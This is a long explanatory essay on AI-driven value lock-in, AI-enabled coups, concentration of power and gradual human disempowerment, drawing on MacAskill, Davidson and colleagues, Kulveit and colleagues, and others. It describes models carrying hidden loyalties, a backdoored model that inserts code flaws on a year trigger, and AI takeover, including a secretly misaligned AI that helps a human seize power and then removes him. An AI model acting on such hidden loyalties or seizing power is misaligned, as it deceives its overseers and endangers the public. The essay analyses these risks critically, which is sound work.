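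They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since a regime could achieve that by stopping all change. They think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside aliens.

### A constitution enforced by AGI

MacAskill describes how this might work in practice. He imagines that a single country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep some constitution in force forever. It would take four steps:

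1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI could run the country, or every military and police robot could be built to obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI and stop anyone from building disloyal robots.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in many places.
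4. It restarts the original AGI from time to time to check that AIs that have kept learning are still loyal to the constitution.

He compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about what their constitution means.

Madison's constitution required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, but it could be amended, so an AGI faithful to it would have accepted abolition once enough states had ratified it. The same four steps would work equally well for a constitution that nobody may amend, and a mistake in such a constitution would be permanent.

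Lock-in doesn't strictly require a single dominant power. One country could lock in its values and institutions within its borders and hold on to a share of world power, or two countries could build AIs to enforce a treaty between them, if each could inspect the other's AIs well enough to trust them. Such treaties could prevent wars that start because neither side believes the other's promises. This gives countries a good reason to develop the means for lock-in, which makes it more likely that somebody will.

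### Immortal rulers, designed children and distant stars

Values could also last because the people who hold them live on. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with himself. Such a regime may be less stable than it sounds. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict. Copies of Stalin seem especially unlikely to be loyal to each other. An AI trained to share Stalin's goals for the country, but not his desire to rule it, would serve him better.

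People can pass on their values before they die, but at present they do so unreliably. If 95% of children kept one of their parents' beliefs and nobody else adopted it, about 60% of people would hold it after ten generations, but only 0.6% after a hundred. If parents could design their children and raised that rate to 99.99%, 99% would still hold it after a hundred generations. Most future minds will probably be AIs, whose preferences somebody has to choose anyway.

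A dictator who could design his subjects' minds could make them sincerely love him, and he would not need to spy on them. Designed minds could also stop moral progress in a free country. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas win mostly because their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who design their children to hold the best opinions of 2050 may prevent anyone from discovering that some of those opinions were wrong.

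Adults could edit themselves too. A religious zealot might choose a faith that no evidence could shake, and a party member might prove his loyalty by making it permanent. Like the ruler who edits out his doubt, they would feel no need to reverse the change. MacAskill expects that respectable communities, not only extremists, might press their members to make themselves incapable of opinions the community finds abhorrent. These edits matter most if the people who make them also hold power for a very long time.

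Settling space could lock in a division of resources without anyone planning it. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first can keep it, though the defender's advantage is a guess because nobody has fought a war between stars. Under a finders-keepers rule, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins would own nearly everything from then on. If governments auctioned the stars, the richest bidders would. Owners might later trade, but what they could buy would depend on what they started with. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies at close to the speed of light. The allocation might therefore happen soon after an intelligence explosion, before most people had thought about it.

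### Lock-in escape velocity

A government that wanted to rule forever could start without all this technology. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, and restates the idea in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*. Finnveden and colleagues had described a similar process. The rulers can spread the cost over centuries, develop the technology as they go, and decide later exactly what to lock in, so lock-in may not happen at any single moment.

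How likely this is to succeed depends on how fast the danger falls. As an illustration, suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first stage, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and half as much in each stage after that. Its chance of lasting indefinitely is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

The risks add up to only 20% even over infinitely many stages, so the chance of survival can't fall below 80%. If the risk instead stays at 10% in every stage, the chance of surviving twenty stages is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and it keeps falling towards zero with more stages.

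Even a constant 10% risk per stage would be a remarkable achievement. If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, twenty stages take more than ten million years, and the risk per year must halve with each stage. By comparison, a government with a constant risk of 1% a year would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that being secure today makes a government more secure in the future. Past governments maintained secret police and loyal armies, but each generation usually had to re-establish its security.

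MacAskill gives several reasons to expect people to try to lock in their values. One is that people have tried before. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Rulers who expected to live for centuries would have selfish as well as ideological reasons to plan that far ahead. Decent people might be tempted too, because leaving the future open risks letting fascists control it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if AI causes centuries' worth of upheaval in a few years, leaders may need far more stable institutions just to last through their own natural lifetimes.

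### Lock-in that nobody intends

Beliefs might also become fixed by accident. Language models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and developers train the next models on what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this loop could trap a whole population in a false belief.

In their mathematical model, people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, such as the true effect of a drug, with some random error. They tell an AI what they believe. The AI pools their beliefs and reports back, and each person combines the report with their own measurements. But the report already contains what that person said earlier, and nobody corrects for this, so everyone counts the same evidence again and again. With N − 1 people, the weight of a piece of evidence changes each time it goes round the loop by a factor of

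(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂,

where λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each person's belief and λ₂ is how far each person trusts the AI's. A value of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own.

If the factor is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth echo of an early error weighs about 117 times as much as the original. New measurements arrive too slowly to correct the error, so the group grows more certain of something false. In a group of 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1. Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust a source less as the group gets larger, so having millions of users would not automatically push it that high.

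They also ran a simulation in which the language model GPT-4.1-Nano played both 100 people, with opinions taken from an online debating forum, and the authority they consulted. The authority had no knowledge of its own and only summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. This shows that the loop can produce agreement even when the authority adds no information. But one model played every part, and the simulated people received no new evidence, which would normally break up a false consensus.

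The third test used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers analysed 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users and measured how varied the users' ideas were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three of the model updates they could study, as the hypothesis predicts. They then followed the most active 1% of users. All six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The researchers don't know why variety dropped, and say the results partially support the hypothesis. A narrower range of ideas over a year of conversations also doesn't show that false beliefs have become impossible to change.

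Later work suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on design. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to give less weight to repeated reports of the same evidence. In a simulated loop, this reduced drift and the errors that followed by 65% to 91% on average. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AIs revising stories lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AIs kept more of it. But even a well-aligned assistant can lock in a user's early preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models how people and assistants influence each other. In the model, an assistant that fits its user closely earns trust, so the user relies on it more and gets stuck with the preferences the assistant learned at the start.

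This kind of feedback probably couldn't preserve a belief for a million years by itself, because developers could retrain the models or people could stop using them. But it could still determine which beliefs are popular when somebody gains the power to make them permanent.

### Would history's constant change continue?

MacAskill argues that values and institutions could become permanently fixed, even though almost nothing in human history has stayed fixed so far. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles. Finnveden and colleagues add that if there is some fixed chance each year of entering a state that nobody can leave, society will eventually enter one. If that chance is one in a thousand, the probability of having entered such a state is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000.

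Both points assume that society can settle into a lasting state, which the sceptic doubts. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critique of MacAskill's earlier book, argues that he offers no way to measure how changeable a society is and little evidence that ours is unusually changeable. The better reply to the sceptic is that past regimes fell to death, foreign rivals, new inventions and disloyal soldiers. If AGI can remove these causes, the long record of fallen regimes is weak evidence about a regime that faces none of them.

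In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and software rots even though it doesn't age. These examples are less convincing than they look, because firms and nations consist of people who retire and disagree, and software rots largely because programmers keep changing the systems around it. A firm also can't restore its founder from a backup to check whether new managers are loyal, whereas an institution run by AI might be able to do the equivalent. Hanson also expects any power that dominated Earth to meet alien rivals in roughly a billion years. That is a reason not to call lock-in permanent, but a billion years is long enough to matter.

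Hanson has a stronger case when he doubts that an AI's values would stay separate from the rest of what it learns. Human values are mixed up with habits and beliefs, and the same may be true of AI. Finnveden and colleagues can't rule this out, and they are less confident about alignment and drift than about the rest of their argument. Restarts and majority votes work well against random drift. If each of 101 AIs had an independent 10% chance of being corrupted, a corrupt majority would be practically impossible. But the AIs would have nearly the same mind, so an argument that persuaded one might persuade them all.

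An institution could protect its values by banning philosophy, and even new technology, so that its AIs never encountered unfamiliar arguments. It would gain stability by sacrificing a great deal, and it would be safe only if it had no rivals that kept learning. Finnveden and colleagues also mention a more hopeful possibility, that careful thought leads every kind of mind to similar moral conclusions. In that case, only institutions that avoided such thought could stay committed to very different values.

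### Do long-term effects wash out?

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the view that in a large class of decisions the best choice is whatever is best for the long-term future. He thinks most actions have no large, lasting effects, citing evidence from economic history. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. A few effects may have lasted much longer, such as lower trust in the parts of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade, but Thorstad notes that such findings are rare and that researchers dispute many of them.

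He also argues that even lasting effects tend to cancel out in expectation, because we can't tell which way they will go. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed Western history, and it is still unclear whether that was for the better. He shows how a sensible person should treat a forecast that is mostly noise. If we start out with no idea whether an action will do good or harm, we should multiply the forecast benefit by

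D = 1/(1 + noise/prior),

where "prior" is the variance of the benefits we thought possible beforehand, and "noise" is the variance of the forecast's errors. If the noise is 99 times as large as the prior, D is 1/100, and a forecast of 1,000 lives saved should count as only ten. Few people have ever checked forecasts made even 20 or 30 years ahead, and Thorstad knows of no study that checks forecasts over centuries outside narrow scientific fields.

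Schwitzgebel's *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* goes further, arguing that if the universe is infinite and every action has endless good and bad effects at random, their total never settles on any value. An action's initial good then makes no difference to the long-run balance. This is a problem for any attempt to add up all the consequences of an action, including those of saving a child today, so it isn't specific to lock-in.

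Thorstad allows for exceptions. One candidate is the search for dangerous asteroids, which found about 95% of the largest ones near Earth for $70 million and could have enormous benefits if it prevented extinction. Many people who think other effects fade over time make the same exception for extinction, and often for AI takeover. MacAskill replies that the exception for takeover is inconsistent. AIs that disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, so preventing takeover changes what kind of civilisation exists, not whether one exists. Anyone who thinks this is worth doing already believes we can predictably improve the distant future in ways other than ensuring it exists. He estimates that the variance in the future's possible value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover, though this is a judgment rather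 than a calculation.

The bombing studies are also a poor guide to lock-in. Hiroshima grew back because the advantages that had drawn people there, such as its harbour and position, survived the war. An AGI that enforced a constitution would also undo disturbances, but it would return society to whatever the constitution required.

Thorstad's point about forecasting is harder to answer, because we can know that something will last without knowing whether it is good. Some cases are easy to judge, such as a regime that would torture its enemies for a million years. But a world constitution that permanently banned the creation of digital minds might prevent either more suffering or more happiness than has ever existed, and nobody has much evidence yet about which.

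## Rule by a few when human cooperation is no longer needed

Anyone who wants to lock in a constitution must first gain enough power to impose it, and until now that has meant persuading many people to help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, clerks can lose paperwork and workers can strike. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals helped turn the public against Nixon, who left office less than ten months later.

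Large conspiracies are also hard to hide. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each of whom has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If the plotters need only ten people because machines do the rest, the chance rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%. Real conspirators influence one another, so these figures are only an illustration, but a ruler gains a lot by needing fewer helpers.

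### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could remove the need for human helpers in a coup, even in an established democracy. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers.

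One danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival power is arming. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, so the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. Nobody has planned a coup, but the robots will now obey some illegal orders. A better rule is hard to write because leaders have legitimate authority, and an army that refused every doubtful order would be useless in a war. If a president and a supreme court disagree about who won an election, human officers can decide then whom to obey, but the developers of a robot army may have made that choice years earlier.

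An AI system might also appear to serve the public while secretly working for one person. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the head of an AI company who has replaced its engineers with obedient AI. That person could order the AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that, until models with the same loyalty were running military systems. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A fixed trigger like this is much simpler than serving someone's interests flexibly for years, and Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that auditors could still easily discover such deception. They were less confident about auditors whose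 own AI was much weaker than the company's.

These two dangers arise mostly after governments and armies have adopted AI. A group with exclusive access to the strongest systems wouldn't have to wait for that. It could use them to design new weapons, take over robots the army already uses, or get excellent advice on how to win an ordinary power struggle. It might not need to defeat the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out.

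Such a group could get far ahead quickly. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. A gap that small matters little while progress is steady. But Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. If that happens, a company with a four-month lead would be as far ahead of its rivals as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a 2019 model that often struggled to write a coherent page.

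The dangers reinforce one another. A president with a private AI strategist could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and a company head could use superior AI to hide an AI system's secret loyalty from auditors. After a successful coup, the new ruler would not have to keep the generals happy, because machines could replace them too. If the coup happened in the country leading in AI, the ruler might dominate the rest of the world and then use the methods of lock-in to stay in power.

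### The 23% estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and AI reliably doing what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both will happen would put this risk at about 11.5%, and would need to consider separately what happens if AI is misaligned.

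Heads of government play a part in over half of that 23%. Two routes contribute the most: either an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or the leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of a company add up to only about 8 percentage points, or a third of the total. nonplus keeps this figure low mainly because the company's home government could notice the company's growing strength and is able to intervene.

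nonplus's estimate relies heavily on judgement. It gives wide ranges and combines gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a forecast into parts makes it easier to see where people disagree, but small differences in the parts can still produce a large difference in the result. If a route to power has four steps, each with a 60% chance given the ones before, its overall chance is 13%. At 70% per step, it is 24%. History offers little guidance, because nobody has ever ruled the world or had such tools for doing it. Another forum essay, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives a probability of over 50% that present trends lead by default to stable autocracy, with the caveat that it is probably wrong in specific ways. These estimates are good evidence that the risk deserves attention, but they are so far apart that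 they don't tell us much about its size.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* gives a similar list of likely culprits. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, which he admits is awkward for the head of one to say. The tools that could let someone seize power are autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and superhuman strategic advice. He would deny China advanced chips and give democracies AI for their defence, but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. This might well prevent an autocracy from winning the race, which is one of the two largest routes to rule by a few. But the other route begins when democratic leaders and the leading AI companies grow closer, which arming democracies encourages, so the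 plan depends on whether anyone can enforce the limits at home.

### Elections without power

Power could end up in a few hands without a coup. Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration* that power is already unequal but still fairly widely spread. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. AI could change this through ordinary business. If a company produced 1% of a country's output and grew by 50% a year while the rest of the economy grew by 10%, it would produce half of the total after about fifteen years. Davidson and colleagues mention the possibility of such a company legally buying control of most of a country's resources and effectively becoming its government.

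In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America where elections continue and the candidate who offers the most generous material benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else reads and believes. Even if these voters were free, well off and able to vote for someone else, they would have lost the power to force a government to respect their vote. A government that ignores an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and a disloyal police force. If machines did all the work, the oligarchs could cancel the benefits or the elections, and people would have little leverage to stop them.

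People might also fail to notice what was happening. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that her big worry is society losing the ability to understand events, either because they move too fast or because powerful people deliberately spread confusion. She expects several such processes to work together rather than one dramatic seizure of power. The oligarchs in her example still choose how to use their power, whereas the next section considers how people could lose their influence without anybody gaining control.

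### Rivals, engineers and slow adoption

Sceptics can point to many obstacles. A coup leader would still face other countries, some with nuclear weapons, and a company with a short lead would still have competitors trying to catch up. Courts, legislatures and the press would also resist. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic complied by shutting them off for every customer until the government lifted the order on June 30. This supports the low estimate for company leaders, because a government that can switch off a company's best products is a serious obstacle. It is less reassuring about heads of government, who could threaten to do the same to any company that refused to cooperate.

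Governments don't always want to act as a check on AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the companies' own boards are responsible for audits, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. The commitment offers little protection if the danger is a company's chief executive, because that executive's own board would have to enforce it.

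Adoption may also be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that powerful inventions take decades to spread through an economy because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity. Police forces and ministries might be slower still, which would give voters and courts time to set rules. But rulers have a stronger motive to automate a disloyal bureaucracy than factory owners had to electrify. Gunitsky reports that the United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of its federal government operations to AI agents within two years, and that a Russian minister thinks AI could replace half of the country's officials. Such plans often slip, but a group with exclusive access to superintelligence might not need anyone else to adopt it.

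Officials can resist being watched, too. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. The bureaucrats it monitored complained, and local governments began to withdraw it in 2019, probably because it worked too well.

Gunitsky's main objection is that rulers who automate still depend on other people. Dictators have usually had to choose between competent subordinates, who might overthrow them, and loyal but incompetent ones. AI seems to offer both competence and loyalty, but somebody has to maintain it, and the ruler can't judge work that technical. Gunitsky calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and later auctioned off the empire. They could delay a warning or change which threats the ruler sees. Most autocracies also can't build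 frontier AI, so their praetorians would be foreigners. The UAE's new data centre, for example, will have American operators who are subject to American law.

This objection applies strongly to anything a dictator could do with the AI of 2026, but engineers are workers too, and AI companies are trying to automate their work. Gunitsky says that AI will need human staff "for the foreseeable future", but adds that a prominent AI researcher he spoke to disagreed. The engineers may protect everyone else for some years, then be replaced just when AI is powerful enough for a coup to matter most. A small group of engineers could also seize power for themselves.

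AI might instead strengthen the public. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, agree that it gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency, but argue that it also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, think AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. One likely weakness is that frightened people hide their opinions, so a dictator's AI would learn from false information. These are good reasons not to assume that AI generally favours tyrants. But exposing a corrupt minister works only if someone can then remove the minister, which still depends on voters, judges or soldiers whom the government needs.

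Several proposals try to keep leaders dependent on other people's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier, and want no single person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train it to obey the law rather than the company. Requiring sales would stop a company from keeping a large lead to itself, though it would also put dangerous abilities on the market. Training models to obey the law doesn't have this problem, but someone outside the company would have to verify that the company had done it honestly. Hadshar told Qureshi that people can draw on centuries of thought about checks and balances, and suggested giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a legislature could at least understand what the executive was doing.

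### Does talk of superintelligence serve its builders?

James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that warnings about superintelligence give power to the people who build it. In his view, executives who say that AI could end civilisation present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to prevent this, a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions by a few people. He also argues that their warnings draw attention away from present harms, such as software that dictates warehouse workers' every movement, and that calling superintelligence inevitable discourages people from asking whether it should exist.

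O'Sullivan thinks the predictions deserve suspicion. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, and the date has kept moving back. He argues that such a date is close enough to attract money now, while nobody has to answer for the prediction until much later.

Much of this is right about incentives. Investors pay more for a company that may be building humanity's last invention, and "someone worse will build it first" can excuse almost any speed. In September, rahulxyz (2026) complained in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that companies calling for slower progress had kept releasing more capable models. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits. Measles is dangerous, even though companies that sell the vaccine gain when parents worry about it. The record of failed predictions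 is also less reassuring now that AI proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and writes most of the code at a leading laboratory.

It would also be odd for AI companies to spread the argument about coups for their own benefit, since it implies that their chief executives are among the people most likely to seize power and that outsiders should audit them. O'Sullivan's best example supports the argument. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. O'Sullivan concludes that commercial interests mattered more than the mission. The case also shows how weak a formal check can be when the leader has staff and money on his side. But Altman needed the support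 of human employees, which a future chief executive with an AI workforce could do without.

### Could a few people rule well?

If a small group did take control, the result would depend on who was in it. The group might use its power to cure diseases and end poverty, and Bostrom pointed out that sharing vast wealth would cost it almost nothing.

There is reason to expect that the few who seize power would be unusually cruel or ruthless. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that the future may depend on the whims of people who happened to want to be dictators. In a 2020 essay, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that Hitler, Stalin and Mao showed traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, and that these traits can help people gain power. For example, if 5% of leaders were ruthless and were twenty times as likely as the rest to seize absolute power, they would make up about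 half of those who seized it.

But AI could weaken the selection by making it easier to take power. A conventional coup requires unusual daring and a willingness to have people shot. If a chief executive could seize power by approving a few instructions, many people who would never lead a conventional coup might be tempted. If the ruthless are only three times as likely as others to seize power, their share drops to about 14%. Davidson and colleagues think that the people most likely to seize power would at first want only a moderate amount of it, and that some might sincerely believe that holding back would lead to disaster.

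Well-meaning rulers can still be wrong. If a ruler has to settle ten moral questions, such as how to treat digital minds, and has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right is about 11%. A free society may do no better at first, but people who lose the argument can keep making it, as opponents of slavery did for generations. The ruler's loyal advisers may be reluctant to press an argument he has rejected, and nobody else can influence the answer.

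Fewer rulers also means fewer views to bargain between. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that differences among powerful people make moral trade possible and plausibly improve reflection, though they also have drawbacks. For example, one group may care most about preserving wild nature on Earth, while another wants as many happy people as possible throughout the galaxy. If both have power, the second can leave Earth alone in return for support elsewhere, and each gets nearly everything it wants. A sole ruler from the second group would have no reason to make this trade, and might cover the Earth with cities to increase the population slightly. But a group with power can also threaten to do what others hate most, a risk that a single good ruler would avoid.

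In the most hopeful case, the ruler uses power to think carefully, or gives it up. Someone with superintelligent advisers, no rivals and centuries to think could order the advisers to attack every opinion he held, and might reach wiser conclusions than any parliament. Some past leaders have given up power or declined to keep it. George Washington declined to seek a third term, and King Juan Carlos, who inherited Franco's powers in 1975, helped Spain become a democracy. But neither man could have governed without other people's cooperation. Juan Carlos faced strikes and popular pressure for reform, and might have lost his throne if he had resisted. A ruler who needed nobody would face no such pressure, so he would share or give up power only if his conscience led him to. Some people's consciences would be strong enough, but the public would not get to choose the ruler.

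### Human takeover and AI takeover

Davidson and colleagues closely compare a coup to an AI takeover. In both cases, humanity builds superhuman AI that then seizes power, either for a small group or for itself. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a post announcing the report on coups, Davidson writes that a single person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so.

He had made the case earlier that year in an essay of rough notes. He argued that current models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people because developers can choose what to reward in an AI and can monitor its behaviour. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in humans because they often helped our ancestors to survive. A human ruler would still have evolved drives, such as the desire for status and revenge, and nothing would restrain them. An AI with strange goals might get rid of people because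 they were in the way, but it would have no particular reason to make them suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, also considers cases in which human decisions about AI could lead to outcomes at least as bad as extinction.

One reply is that the kindness of current models is weak evidence about the models that would take over. An AI that seizes power has, in most cases, shown that its training failed, so it probably isn't kind. Seizing power suggests bad character in a human too, but even a selfish dictator usually loves somebody, enjoys music or conversation, and would want there to be conscious people in the future. An AI's goals could lack all of this, like those of the hypothetical paperclip maximiser.

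The comparison therefore depends on how likely a human ruler is to be cruel, and not only on how good a typical one would be. As an illustration, call the best possible future 100 and an empty one 0. Suppose an ordinary dictator would produce a future worth 30, a sadistic one would produce −100, and an AI takeover would be worth 5 on average. If p is the chance that the dictator is sadistic, human takeover is the better of the two when

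30(1 − p) − 100p > 5,

which means when p is below about 19%. Nobody knows what the true numbers are, but reasonable people could easily end up on either side of that line. Anyone who thinks AI takeover would probably produce a rich civilisation of happy minds will also put its value well above 5.

Hadshar, who tries to explain the distinction between human and AI takeovers in *New 80k problem profile*, reports hearing two objections to making it. One is that most takeovers would involve both humans and AI seeking power, and the other is that most of the future's value would be lost either way. The first is plausible, since Davidson and colleagues describe a coup in which a secretly misaligned AI helps a human seize power and then removes him. The second is true of the example above, where both outcomes lose at least 70 of the possible 100 points. But it leaves out the difference between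 an empty future and a cruel one, which on that scale is as large as the difference between an empty future and the best one.

The distinction also matters for policy because some protections against one kind of takeover increase the risk of the other. A government worried about misaligned AI might combine all frontier development into a single project, so that developers don't have to neglect safety to stay ahead of competitors. But that would also make it easier for a president or the project's director to use the AI to seize power. With several competing projects, no single leader would have exclusive access to the best AI, but each project would have less time to check that its systems were safe. Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding a single project unless other risks make it necessary. If a government builds one anyway, they recommend dividing authority over it among many people.

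## Competition that no one controls: loss of human influence and erosion of values

Dividing power among many governments and companies makes a coup harder, but it also leaves them competing with one another. Suppose a hundred shipping companies compete on price, and their owners would all rather keep their staff. If one owner replaces the managers with cheaper AI that works around the clock, the others have to do the same or lose their customers, and no owner can stop this alone.

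Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many such steps could permanently remove humanity's influence, even if nobody stages a coup and every AI system does what its owner asks. They think societies have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. More importantly, economies, cultures and states have always needed human work and thought, so they had to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. Much of the deliberate steering also depends on that need, since a strike achieves nothing if the employer can do without the strikers.

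### How each system stops needing people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Firms mostly make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, the money will go to whoever owns the AI, and firms will make what those owners want. Some of the owners might be companies that AI systems run by themselves, and these companies might spend their profits on more computers.

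People could become richer and still lose their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose people own half of all wealth and it grows by 5% a year, while the other half belongs to automated companies and grows by 25%. After fifty years, people are eleven times as rich but own only about 0.02% of everything. The companies could then outbid people for land and electricity. A family might have endless films and free medical advice but struggle to afford bread, because companies would pay more for farmland to build data centres than farmers could pay to grow wheat there.

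Ideas also compete, and so far they have needed people to spread them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people limited the harm an idea could do, because customs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems come to write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread because machines pass it on easily, even if it harms people.

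Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies then adopted the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage and spread because it fascinated people, so it is weak evidence that harmful ideas could survive without human interest.

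A government that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to build schools and keep people fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education, and democracy followed about two generations later. A government that taxed automated companies and defended itself with robots would have less reason to educate people or keep them content. It might still hold elections, but if AI drafted laws too complicated for anyone to follow, voters and ministers would be choosing between policies they didn't understand.

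### Why the losses reinforce one another

When one of these systems fails people, another may correct it, as governments do today when they regulate markets. Kulveit and colleagues argue that one system's influence on another can also make things worse. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape the law and public attitudes, and AI companies would have far more money to oppose rules they disliked.

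Even well-meant corrections can solve one problem and create another. Suppose a state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a generous income. The payments would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the tokens AI models process, argues that such a law must pass before governments lose their incentive to look after people. That is good advice about timing, but the tax itself would make the state depend more on AI and less on its citizens, so it would need to come with protections for their political rights.

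Kulveit and colleagues cite Morgan MacInnes and co-authors, who argue that competition between states forces them to adopt whatever works, even when it harms their own people. A country that kept human judges and officials might become poorer and weaker than a neighbour that replaced them with AI.

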